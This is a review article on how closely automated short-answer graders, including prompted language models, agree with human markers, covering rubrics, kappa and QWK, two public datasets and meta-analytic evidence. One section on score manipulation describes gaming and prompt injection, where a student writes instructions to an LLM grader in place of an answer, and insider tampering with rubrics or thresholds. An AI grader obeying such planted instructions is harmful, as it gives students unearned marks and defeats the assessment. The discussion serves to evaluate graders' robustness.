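# How closely language models match human graders on short answers, and what happens when answers are written to fool them

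## How short answers are graded and how agreement is measured

Automated short-answer grading uses software to mark written responses of a few words to a few sentences. The answers are marked for their content and not for the quality of the writing, which distinguishes the task from essay scoring. Researchers were trying it by the late 1980s, and by about 2010 Maryland was using commercial software to score science questions in its state assessment. Large language models have reduced the setup needed for a new question, because they can apply a written marking guide without first training on hundreds of marked answers. Researchers judge these systems mainly by how often their scores match those of human markers. Fewer studies have tested whether the scores still match when an answer is written to gain marks it doesn't deserve.

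Two words need fixing at the start. The automated system that assigns the score is the grader; people who score answers are human markers.

### One question and its rubric

*Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model* (Yoon, 2023) reprints a typical case from a school science test. Students read another group's procedure for an acid-rain experiment, which was to weigh four samples, pour vinegar into four containers and, some steps later, let the samples dry for thirty minutes and weigh them again. They then had to name at least three more pieces of information they would need to repeat the experiment. Each piece that matches the rubric, the written rules for what an answer must contain at each score, earns one mark, up to 3. One student asked for the group's start and finish times, the amount of vinegar, and the size of each sample. Yoon scored each part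 separately, giving 0 for the times, 1 for the vinegar and 0 for the sizes, for a total of 1 out of 3.

Asking for the size of the samples seems sensible, but the grade depends heavily on what the rubric lists. Yoon also found answers that human markers gave full marks even though their content was not on the rubric's list. Human and automated markers both have to decide how far to go beyond the rubric's exact wording.

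Other rubrics count key elements. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a biology question on the steps of protein synthesis, with levels for four elements, three, one or two, and "other". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) examines a reading question with a conditional rubric. Students must name one character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story, and the detail earns nothing unless the trait is acceptable. Children often wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which are an emotion and an action in one scene rather than traits.

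### Kinds of grader

A matching grader compares a new answer with answers that people have already marked and copies the score of the closest one. The US National Board of Medical Examiners built such a system, which Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023) describe in *ACTA*. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample question. The examinee must name the most likely diagnosis for a 26-year-old man who has tingling fingers and toes, spreading weakness and no tendon reflexes two weeks after a respiratory infection. Both "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are correct, though they share no words.

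The system converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It finds the nearest human-marked response and copies its label, correct or incorrect, if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. Low-confidence answers go to a human marker, which is called deferral. A related design matches the answer against the rubric's description of each score level. Sun and colleagues point out that this design handles a new rubric easily, but the model has to process every answer once per score level.

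To build a fine-tuned encoder model, developers take a general language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and train it further on many marked answers until it maps an answer directly to a score. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, used 669 students' responses to fit twenty classifiers, one for each of ten rubric criteria on each of two biology questions. One drawback of this approach is that it needs marked answers. Another is that the usual design has a fixed set of outputs, so a model built for scores of 0 to 3 doesn't fit a question scored 0 to 2. Sun and colleagues had to leave one standard dataset out of their fixed-output comparison for this reason.

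The newest approach is to prompt a generative model with the question, the rubric, the answer and sometimes a reference answer, and have it write a score. The prompt may also include a few marked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues gave their models up to ten examples per criterion, half of them positive, then ran each judgement three times and kept the majority result.

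This approach leaves the model unchanged, so the grader is controlled mainly through the rubric's wording. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) improve a grader only by editing its rubric. They count errors separately at each boundary between neighbouring scores, because the same edit can correct some grades and introduce errors in others. Stricter requirements for a 4, for example, will correctly lower some inflated 4s to 3 but wrongly lower some deserved ones, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two effects.

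Encoders and decoders are two types of language model. An encoder, such as BERT, processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word draws on the words both before and after it. Developers train it to fill in hidden words. It outputs a set of numbers, which a small added layer converts into a score. A decoder, such as a GPT model, works from left to right, using only the earlier text at each point. Developers train it to predict the next word, and it gives a score by writing one. Hardy argues that encoders are better suited to grading because the evidence for a score can be anywhere in an answer.

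Some systems combine the two approaches. Sun and colleagues use decoders without having them write anything. They feed in the answer and all the rubric levels together, then score each level from the model's internal numbers at the end of that level. Because decoders read from left to right, the numbers for the last level depend on the levels listed before it, and the team had to block those connections to make the method work better on unfamiliar rubrics. Yoon's system uses a generative model to pick out the relevant parts of an answer and a matching model to score them.

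### Measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the grader and the human marker give the same score. It is simple to understand, but it can easily be misleadingly high when one score is common. In Yoon's data, 53% of the answers scored 0, so a program that gave every answer a 0 would reach 53% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed exact agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side awards each score, then

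$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The program that always awards 0 gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether the grader was one mark out or three. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the most common measure for ordered scores, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The formula that Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) give in *S-GRADES* amounts to

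$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where each $D$ is a weighted total of disagreements, the first over the actual scores and the second over the scores expected by chance. An answer with human score $h$ and grader score $g$ adds $\left(\frac{h-g}{k-1}\right)^2$ to the total, and $k$ is the number of possible scores.

Suppose a human marker and a grader each score 100 answers from 0 to 2, with this result:

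| | Grader 0 | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Human 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The two graders give the same score to 80 of the 100 answers, those on the diagonal, so exact agreement is 80%. Each grader scores 35 answers as 0, 35 as 1 and 30 as 2, which makes chance agreement 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335), or 0.70.

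QWK gives an error of one mark a weight of 1/4 and an error of two marks a weight of 1. All twenty errors are of one mark, so their weighted total is 5. By chance, we would expect 45.5 answers to be one mark apart and 21 to be two marks apart, for a weighted total of 32.4. QWK is therefore 1 − 5/32.4, or 0.85.

If the grader had given a 2 to the five answers in the first row that it scored 1, they would have received full marks even though the human marker gave them 0. The weighted total of errors would rise to 8.75, compared with the 33.75 expected by chance.

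| Measure | Five answers scored 1 | The same five scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| QWK | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Mean bias | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Exact agreement and kappa do not register the change at all, since the number of mismatches is the same.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and its maximum is also 1. Mean bias is the average of the grader's score minus the human score, so it is positive when the grader is more lenient than the human on average and negative when it is harsher.

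Correlation is blind to a constant shift. Take answers that human markers score 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, and a grader that gives every one of them a mark less. The scores line up perfectly, so the correlation is 1. Yet exact agreement is zero, mean bias is −1 and every student has lost a mark. QWK does notice, and falls to 0.57, because it can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{QWK} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(h,g)}{s_h^2 + s_g^2 + (\bar h - \bar g)^2}$$

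with $h$ for the human scores, $g$ for the grader's, and $s^2$ for the variance of each. The squared gap between the two averages sits in the denominator. Squaring also makes small gaps smaller, though: if the average gap in this example were a fifth of a mark, with nothing else changed, it would pull QWK down only from 1 to about 0.97. A grader can be mildly but consistently harsh and still look excellent on either measure, which is a good reason to want the mean bias printed next to them.

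### ASAP-SAS and SciEntsBank

Two public datasets appear repeatedly in this research. The acid-rain, protein-synthesis and Rose questions come from ASAP-SAS, the short-answer part of the Automated Student Assessment Prize. The Hewlett Foundation funded this competition in 2012 with $100,000 in prizes, and 256 teams entered. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition. Several US states supplied the answers, which came from tenth graders except on question 10, where they came from eighth graders. The training set contains 17,043 answers, each scored by two human markers. The rubrics do not include spelling or grammar, according to *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024).

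| Question | Subject | Scale | Average words | QWK between human markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 0–3 | 47 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Science | 0–3 | 59 | 0.92 |
| 3 | English | 0–2 | 48 | 0.75 |
| 4 | English | 0–2 | 40 | 0.74 |
| 5 | Biology | 0–3 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 6 | Biology | 0–3 | 23 | 0.96 |
| 7 | English | 0–2 | 41 | 0.97 |
| 8 | English | 0–2 | 53 | 0.86 |
| 9 | English | 0–2 | 50 | 0.81 |
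| 10 | Science | 0–2 | 41 | 0.88 |

The winning entry in 2012, long before large language models, reached an average QWK of 0.75 on the test answers using hand-written patterns for key concepts and statistics on which words occur. The data have some flaws. Some students wrote by hand and someone typed up their answers later, stray spaces break up words in the responses to question 10, and a few high-scoring responses seem to be cut off after the opening words.

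SciEntsBank comes from a research competition that Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) report in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*. It contains roughly 10,000 student answers to 197 questions in 15 areas of science, and each question comes with a reference answer instead of a rubric. One question is about how students separated salt from water in a class experiment. The reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt, and one student wrote "The water dried up and left the salt."

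Each answer has one of five labels instead of a mark: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject (as with "I don't know"). The organisers also merged these into a three-label version and a correct/incorrect version. About 40% of the answers are correct. The organisers removed questions that depended on charts the text could not convey and questions with several unrelated right answers, so the dataset is somewhat tidier than a real test.

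Its most useful feature is its three separate tests. The first contains new answers to questions in the training data, the second contains answers to new questions in the same subject areas, and the third covers three science modules that are absent from the training data. A fine-tuned grader that does well only on the first test has learned more about those particular questions than about the science.

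QWK and correlation make little sense for the five labels because the labels have no natural order (a contradictory answer is not one step below an irrelevant one). *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and relies on accuracy and kappa. Other studies report F1, which combines the share of answers the grader gave a label that actually belong under it with the share of answers belonging under that label that the grader found. "Three-way" results may use different labels. The original version has correct, contradictory and incorrect, while Sun and colleagues regrouped the same answers into correct, partially correct and incorrect.

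### Why human markers are the yardstick

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question has no key to check answers against. A person scores each answer by applying a rubric, and another competent person will sometimes score it differently. The agreement between two human markers therefore gives a rough idea of how much consistency the question and its rubric allow. On ASAP-SAS, a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.74 between a grader and a human marker would match the agreement between humans on question 4 but be far below it on question 7.

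Yoon's results can be judged against the agreement between human markers. On four ASAP-SAS science and biology questions, the two human markers reached a QWK of 0.96. A fine-tuned BERT model trained on 5,226 marked answers reached 0.88, and Yoon's mixed system, which needed only 64, reached 0.73. The human figure shows that agreement higher than 0.88 is possible. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues also had a second biology expert mark the same test answers as the models, so they could check whether the answers that are hard for a model are also hard for a person.

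Higgins and colleagues noticed that human agreement on some ASAP-SAS questions was well above what earlier short-answer studies had found, and they could not confirm that the two markers had always worked independently. If the second marker sometimes knew the first one's score, the human agreement figures are too high, and automated graders look worse by comparison than they should.

Measured agreement also depends on which human score counts as the truth. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) documents that, in the essay half of the same competition, the official score was the sum of the two markers' scores on some tasks and the lower or the higher of the two on others. An average of two markers' scores is steadier than either score alone, so "better than human agreement" may mean only that a grader agrees with the average more closely than the markers agree with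 each other.

Two human graders who agree may both overlook the same kind of error. Their agreement on ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how people or software would grade an answer written to mislead them.

### Who might try to manipulate a score

Gaming means writing or altering an answer to raise its score without showing more knowledge. Higgins and colleagues warned in 2014 that a grader can do well by relying on surface features that usually accompany understanding, such as particular words, but will fail once people learn to supply those features without the understanding. One way to game the medical examination is to give the right diagnosis alongside plausible wrong ones. The board's guidelines treat such an answer as incorrect, so a grader that accepts it produces a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of answers deserving no credit that the grader marks correct.

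Prompt injection is a form of gaming in which a student writes instructions to the grader instead of answering the question. It mainly affects prompted generative models, because they receive their grading instructions and the student's answer as a single text. A BERT-style classifier does not follow instructions, although irrelevant words can still shift its score. Success rates for both kinds of manipulation have varied widely between tests.

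The student is the most obvious person to suspect of trying to fool a grader, but has the fewest means of doing so. A student controls the wording of one answer, usually has one attempt, and cannot see the details of the rubric or the grader's settings. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues use "gaming" for deliberate attempts by such examinees, in particular those who don't know the answer.

A coaching service, like a single student, can influence the grader only through written answers. But it can collect questions, answers and scores from many clients, work out what earns marks, and teach that to all of them. A weakness in the grader then affects hundreds of scripts instead of one.

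Someone with access to the grading system, such as an administrator or a contractor, has far more ways to change a result. They could edit an answer after the student has submitted it, or change the rubric, the few-shot examples, the threshold for deferral or the recorded score. With a matching grader, one mislabelled stored answer could change the result for every later answer that resembles it. Apart from edits to submitted answers, these changes leave the student's text intact, so they are not gaming in the strict sense and no check on the text of answers will find them.

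## What reviews of many studies find

A single agreement figure depends on the question, the rubric, the model and the measure, so researchers have tried to draw more general conclusions by combining many such figures. The most detailed attempt, Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (March 2026), is a meta-analysis, a statistical study of other studies' results. It covers 890 QWK figures for the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Other reviews cover more datasets and more kinds of grader, but they tally findings without analysing them statistically.

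### Hardy's meta-analysis

The 890 results come from eight studies published between 2019 and 2026. Each result is for one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one question. Hardy included only studies that used a pretrained transformer (the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT) and made QWK available for all ten questions. The analysis left out ensembles, which combine the scores of several models. The best results on ASAP-SAS come from ensembles fine-tuned separately for each question, so the pooled figures understate how closely models can match human graders.

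QWK cannot go above 1, which makes gains near the top harder to achieve than gains in the middle. Hardy therefore applies Fisher's transformation to each figure before the analysis:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\mathrm{QWK}}{1-\mathrm{QWK}}$$

A rise in QWK from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.07 to $z$, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36.

A regression then estimates how $z$ varies with the type of question, the type and size of model, the model's vocabulary, and the agreement between human markers. Results that share a study, question, model or training method tend to be similar, so treating all 890 as independent would make the estimates look far too certain. The regression therefore gives each of these groups its own adjustment, called a random effect. Hardy fits six versions of increasing complexity, then refits the most complex by Bayesian methods because its 175 parameters are a lot to estimate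 from eight studies.

The table gives the Bayesian estimates. The last column converts each one into a change from a QWK of 0.77, which is roughly what the regression predicts for an encoder on a science question.

| Factor | Estimate (95% interval) | QWK of 0.77 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question instead of science | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03) | 0.67 |
| Decoder instead of encoder | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.14) | 0.56 |
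| Model ten times larger | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.79 |
| Higher agreement between humans | 0.00 (−0.27 to 0.28) | 0.77 |

In the abstract, Hardy reports that decoders underperform encoders by 0.37. This figure comes from a regression coefficient of −0.39 on Fisher's scale, converted back by reversing the transformation for that number alone. The actual gap in QWK depends on the starting point. From 0.77, the drop is 0.21, which is still large but not much more than half of 0.37. In the limitations section, Hardy tells readers to consider only the direction of the coefficients and not their size. That advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with reporting 0.37 in the abstract.

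The reading result is the steadiest of the four, with an interval that excludes zero in every version of the regression. Hardy suggests that reading questions depend more on meaning, while science answers are easier to score from particular facts and words. That may be right, but the comparison uses only five reading and five science questions from one competition, and their scoring scales also differ. All five reading questions are scored from 0 to 2, whereas four of the five science questions go up to 3, and QWK tends to be higher on longer scales.

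Agreement between human markers does not predict how well a model will do. Question 7, about Rose's character, is the clearest case. Human markers reached a QWK of 0.97 on it, their highest on any question, while the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. Hardy gave models more detailed instructions, the whole story and prompts that encouraged reasoning, but saw little improvement.

So a question that is easy for people can be hard for models. The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Human markers agreed less on four of the five reading questions than on any science question, so the regression relies largely on question 7 to separate the effect of human agreement from that of reading, and the interval is wide as a result. At the interval's upper end, a model with a QWK of 0.65 on the question with the lowest human agreement could reach about 0.80 on the one with the highest, and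 ten questions are too few to rule that out.

Hardy also finds that agreement is best when a model's vocabulary is neither small nor very large. The vocabulary is the fixed list of words and word fragments that a model splits text into. A small one may break a misspelt word into many pieces, and a very large one includes fragments that rarely appeared in the training data. This explanation relies on how young children spell, though, and most ASAP-SAS answers came from tenth graders. Vocabulary size is also correlated with model family, as Hardy acknowledges, so the pattern may reflect some other difference between the families.

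### Encoders, decoders and fine-tuning

Hardy argues that the decoders show lower agreement because their training rewards fluent text and familiar surface patterns more than stable judgement. But the encoders and decoders in the data also differ in another way, which complicates this explanation.

| Results | Fine-tuned | Prompted only |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 320 | 0 |
| Decoders | 80 | 490 |

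Every encoder was fine-tuned on marked answers, because BERT-style encoders do not follow prompts. Only one in seven decoder results came from a fine-tuned model, so most of the comparison is between fine-tuned encoders and prompted decoders.

The random effect for training method can do little to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Hardy sorts training into four categories, and the one for ordinary fine-tuning appears to contain exactly the 320 encoder results. The 80 fine-tuned decoder results are in a separate category, for a method that trains a small set of added weights. Each training category therefore contains only one architecture. When Hardy adds the training effect to the regression, the interval for the decoder gap widens from between −0.42 and −0.07 to between −0.78 and 0.05, as one would expect if the data cannot separate the two effects. The interval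 also includes zero in the three more complex versions that follow, but not in the Bayesian refit.

Sivakumar and colleagues supplied 360 of the 570 decoder results. Those 360 all came from prompted models and had a median QWK of 0.45. Jiang and Bosch, who prompted GPT-4, had a median of 0.63. Hardy suspects that Sivakumar and colleagues matched answers to the wrong scores on question 3, where their results look like chance, and reports leaving those results out. But the list of included data has 60 results for each of their six models, which fits ten questions rather than nine, so some of those results may have stayed in the main analysis.

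Hardy reran the analysis without this study and another that contained doubtful results, which left 490 figures. The penalty for reading questions remained in all nine versions of the analysis, but the advantage of size disappeared. The decoder gap was negative in all nine, but its interval included zero in eight, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the abstract suggests. Hardy also notes that, for several questions, agreement varied more between studies and training methods than between models.

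Other comparisons have the same weakness. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues list several studies in which fine-tuned BERT models beat GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the GPT models had at most a few examples in their prompts. A fair test of architecture would require fine-tuning both kinds of model on the same answers.

A fair comparison would also have to control for how each model produces its score. Sun and colleagues cite research in which decoders classify well when a program reads their internal numbers instead of having them write an answer. They also cite evidence that models can hold facts internally that they fail to state reliably. Some of the decoders' deficit may therefore come from asking them to write a score. *Alice* (2026), a benchmark of German short answers, adds a practical argument that generating text piece by piece wastes computation, because choosing a rubric level is a classification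 task.

Hardy's data are fairly good evidence that fine-tuned models have usually beaten prompted ones on these ten questions. A school board with thousands of marked answers can act on that finding, but it does not show that decoders are unsuited to grading.

### Results from newer models

The decoders in the meta-analysis include GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, along with open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hardy uses a scale where human agreement is 0 and the 2012 baseline is −1. The best prompted GPT-4 result scores −1.52, which means it matched human markers less closely than the 2012 software did.

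Newer models have superseded all of these, and there appear to be no published results from the leading models of 2026 on the full set of ten questions. Researchers have tested recent models on other grading tasks. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to grade answers to their own biology questions. On Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a leaderboard for grading handwritten mathematics, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in November 2026 with 91.3% accuracy, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 90.5%. Accuracy on mathematics can't be converted into QWK on reading questions, so these figures don't measure the current gap between models and human markers, but they are a good reason not to assume it is still as large as it was for GPT-4.

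### Do studies leave out bad results?

Hardy found 75 studies that tested a pretrained transformer on ASAP-SAS in some form, and 65 of them did not report QWK, did not cover all ten questions, or both. According to Hardy, researchers who reported only some questions tended to drop those on which models score lowest, and none reported only the low-scoring ones. Hardy concludes that "studies are shielding null or 'bad' results".

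If that is true, much of the published agreement on ASAP-SAS is too high. But Hardy deliberately does not name the excluded papers or list which questions each one used, so readers cannot check the pattern. The counts are also inconsistent. Taking 65 from 75 leaves ten studies, but Hardy counts nine that qualified, removes three of those and still ends up with eight. Hardy also puts the share that failed the criteria at "far more than 90%", but 65 out of 75 is 87%.

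Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, reviewed 107 studies published since January 2023. QWK was the most common measure of agreement, but only 41.8% of the studies used it, so leaving it out is not suspicious in itself. It also does not suit unordered labels like those of SciEntsBank. The omission is harder to defend on ASAP-SAS, where QWK has been the standard measure since 2012.

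It is hard to infer researchers' motives from the questions they choose. Pu and colleagues, whose method counts errors at each boundary between neighbouring scores, used only question 1, a science question. They say they chose it because all four of its scores have enough answers to study the three boundaries (between 237 and 366 per score in their training data). They also state that they do not claim the result carries over to the other nine questions. None of this looks like concealment, but no reading question has four possible scores, so their requirement ruled out every reading question. Enough choices of this kind, each of them reasonable, would skew the published record towards the questions that models handle best. Hardy has a plausible case that the record is skewed, but very little evidence about why.

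### What the broader reviews add

Li and colleagues view prompted models more favourably than Hardy does. In their preliminary analysis, these models are reaching parity with older transformer methods such as fine-tuned BERT. The two findings can both be true, because Li and colleagues looked across many datasets, whereas Hardy has one, and 360 of Hardy's 490 prompted results come from a single weak study. A tally of studies is also of little use for judging any particular question.

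Emirtekin (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment*, reviewed 49 studies from 2018 to 2024. Agreement ranged very widely, from a QWK of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.95 down to a correlation of 0.38 and an intraclass correlation of 0.45 (a measure of consistency between raters, with a maximum of 1). Much of this spread comes from comparing different systems on different tasks. The 0.99 belongs to ACTA, the matching grader for medical short answers, and both low figures come from a study in which GPT-4 scored essays by learners of English. Thirty of the 49 studies were about essays and only 16 about short answers.

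Even among the short-answer studies, QWK ranges from 0.47 on 638 Indonesian answers to 0.99 for ACTA. GPT-4 reached 0.91 on 1,068 reading-comprehension answers after seeing a few marked examples, so reading questions are not always hard for a prompted decoder. However, those answers had only three score levels, and the questions may have been easier than those in ASAP-SAS.

The figures in this review also tend to overstate how well the models grade. When a study tested several models, Emirtekin generally lists the best one, while Hardy includes poor results as well as good ones. A school that picks a model in advance should expect a result closer to the middle of a study's results than to the maximum.

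*Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2026) reviews 42 studies of grading and feedback, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Models did worse than human markers in 11 cases and about as well in 12. They did best on short, clearly structured answers when given a detailed rubric or a sample answer. Models were more lenient than people in some studies and harsher in others, and in several they avoided the extremes of the scale. This variation is a reason to check a grader's mean bias on each new test.

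Fairness testing is a clearer gap. Li and colleagues found that 55% of the studies they reviewed acknowledge fairness as an issue, but only 11.2%, about twelve studies, test for it. In an example of what such a test might look for, Hardy asked ChatGPT in May 2024 to score the spelling and grammar of a third grader's story twice, changing one word in the prompt to describe the student as White or Black. The story got 1 out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when described as Black. With only one output for each version, the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The example illustrates the risk, but measuring it would require repeating the comparison over many answers and runs.

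Tests with answers written to fool the grader are even rarer in these reviews. Hardy includes no variable for manipulated answers in the regression and mentions prompt injection only when discussing bias. Li and colleagues' summary covers agreement, fairness and student diversity, but not manipulation. Emirtekin mentions adversarial attacks only as a data security issue. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* limits its discussion of risks to errors, bias, invented content and loss of privacy. Researchers have run such tests, but the reviews' agreement figures do not include their results.

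Emirtekin cites one study close to the problem of answers written to fool a grader. GPT-4 marked dental students' examination essays with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 against human markers, which counts as excellent consistency, but it failed to penalise inaccurate or irrelevant content.

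## Experiments that vary the dataset, the rubric and the model

The studies Hardy pooled differ in several ways at once, whereas a single experiment can vary one factor and hold the others fixed. Researchers have done this with the number of score categories, the quality of the answers, the detail of the rubric and the questions, and agreement changes considerably with each.

### More score categories

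SciEntsBank is convenient for testing the first factor because it has three labelling schemes, with two, three and five categories. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), grade answers under each scheme without fine-tuning. The prompt contained the question, the reference answer and guidelines for the labels. With two categories, the model agreed with the human marker on 76% of answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.51. With five, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

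Some of this fall is unavoidable. A model that mistakes a contradictory answer for an irrelevant one makes an error under the five-label scheme but not under the two-label one, where both count as incorrect. Chance agreement also falls, from about 51% with two labels to 35% with five, as calculated from the reported figures. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for the extra ways to confuse two kinds of wrong answer. The lower kappa therefore doesn't show that the model is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when it has more labels.

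The model wasn't especially good at correct/incorrect grading to begin with. It mislabeled one answer in four, so Deng and colleagues seem generous in describing models of this kind as highly effective at the task. If about 40% of the answers in their sample were correct, as in the dataset as a whole, a program that called every answer incorrect would have been right about 60% of the time.

With five labels, the model most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", in both directions. People also disagree about how complete an answer has to be, which is what those errors concern. The model also frequently labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct, which is harder to excuse because it gives credit to students who haven't addressed the question. Overall, it was more lenient than the human markers.

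### Partly correct answers

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues also found that most of the errors on their two biology questions involved partial credit. One asks how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise, and the other asks why a man with anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, finds exercise difficult. Both use the same ten yes-or-no criteria, each for one element of a full explanation, such as a change in the rate of energy production.

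For the test set, 152 Israeli high-school students each answered both questions in Hebrew. The biology education expert who developed the questions and the rubric supplied the reference marks. For each answer, the team counted how many of the ten criteria another grader scored differently from this expert. The other graders were a second human expert, a fine-tuned BERT-style model, GPT-4o, and the then-leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

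The table gives the average number of criteria scored differently. The generative models had ten marked examples per criterion.

| Question and criteria met | Second human | Fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoking, 5 of 10 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Smoking, 10 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
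| **Smoking, average** | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Anaemia, 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia, 5 of 10 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Anaemia, 10 of 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 |
| **Anaemia, average** | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 3.86 |

The averages weight each of the eleven possible scores equally, however many students received it, so they don't measure the error for a typical student.

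Both GPT models did well on answers that met all the criteria and fairly well on those that met none. On answers that met half, they got more than two criteria in ten wrong. The fine-tuned model also did worse in the middle of the scale than at the bottom, but its average error was no higher than 1.5 at any score. The second human grader was not clearly less accurate in the middle.

If a grader missed a fixed share of the points students made and wrongly credited a fixed share of those they didn't, its errors would rise or fall steadily from the lowest score to the highest, and would not ordinarily peak in the middle. So the same criteria are probably harder to judge in a mixed answer, where a vague phrase might or might not amount to the point in the rubric.

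The effect on students' total marks may be smaller than the table suggests, because a grader that wrongly credits one criterion and wrongly refuses another still arrives at the right total. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues do not report which way the errors went, but at the two ends of the scale they can go only one way. On the anaemia question, Claude credited answers that had nothing correct with 5.57 criteria on average and withheld 2.18 from perfect answers, so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. Yet it was the best of the generative models on the smoking question, which has the same rubric and calls for the same kind of explanation, so a school that tested it only on that question would not have discovered the problem.

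The study does not explain Claude's swing. One possible cause is that the team used the same prompts for every generative model, though an earlier project had designed them for GPT-4o. That might also be why GPT-5.2 did no better than its predecessor.

Two other features of the design favour the second human and the fine-tuned model. The two experts had marked about 5% of an earlier set of answers together and another 20% separately, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.98 on each criterion, and they reviewed the rubric again before the test. Two teachers picked at random, without this shared practice, would probably agree less. The first expert also marked most of the training answers, so the fine-tuned model was trained largely on the marks of the person it was then compared with.

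Marked examples helped the generative models mainly with partly correct answers. With two examples instead of ten, GPT-4o's average error rose from 1.40 to 1.89 on smoking and from 1.38 to 2.01 on anaemia. For answers that met five criteria, it rose from 2.40 to 3.50 on smoking and from 2.22 to 3.33 on anaemia. It did not rise for perfect answers. Going from six examples to ten made little difference.

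All of this comes from two very similar questions. Still, overall agreement would be higher in a class where most students understood the topic fully or not at all than in one where most partly understood it, even with the same grader and rubric.

### Answers that many models get wrong

Another way to sort answers is by how many models mislabel them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this with item response theory, which test designers normally use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The paper puts the models in the place of the students and the students' answers in the place of the questions.

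Seventeen open models, with between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, put one of five labels on each answer in SciEntsBank and in Beetle, a companion dataset of answers about basic electricity and electronics. The probability that model $i$ labels answer $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j + u)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's grading ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the answer, and $u$ adjusts for how well that model does on that particular question. Leaving $u$ aside, a model has a 50% chance with an answer whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73% if the answer is one unit easier and 27% if it is one unit harder.

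The researchers then divided the answers into five equal groups by difficulty. The results for five of the models on SciEntsBank were:

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3 medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

The numbers in the last column are low largely because the difficulty of an answer is based on the errors of these same seventeen models. The hardest fifth therefore consists of the answers that most of them got wrong. For comparison, picking labels at random would give 20%.

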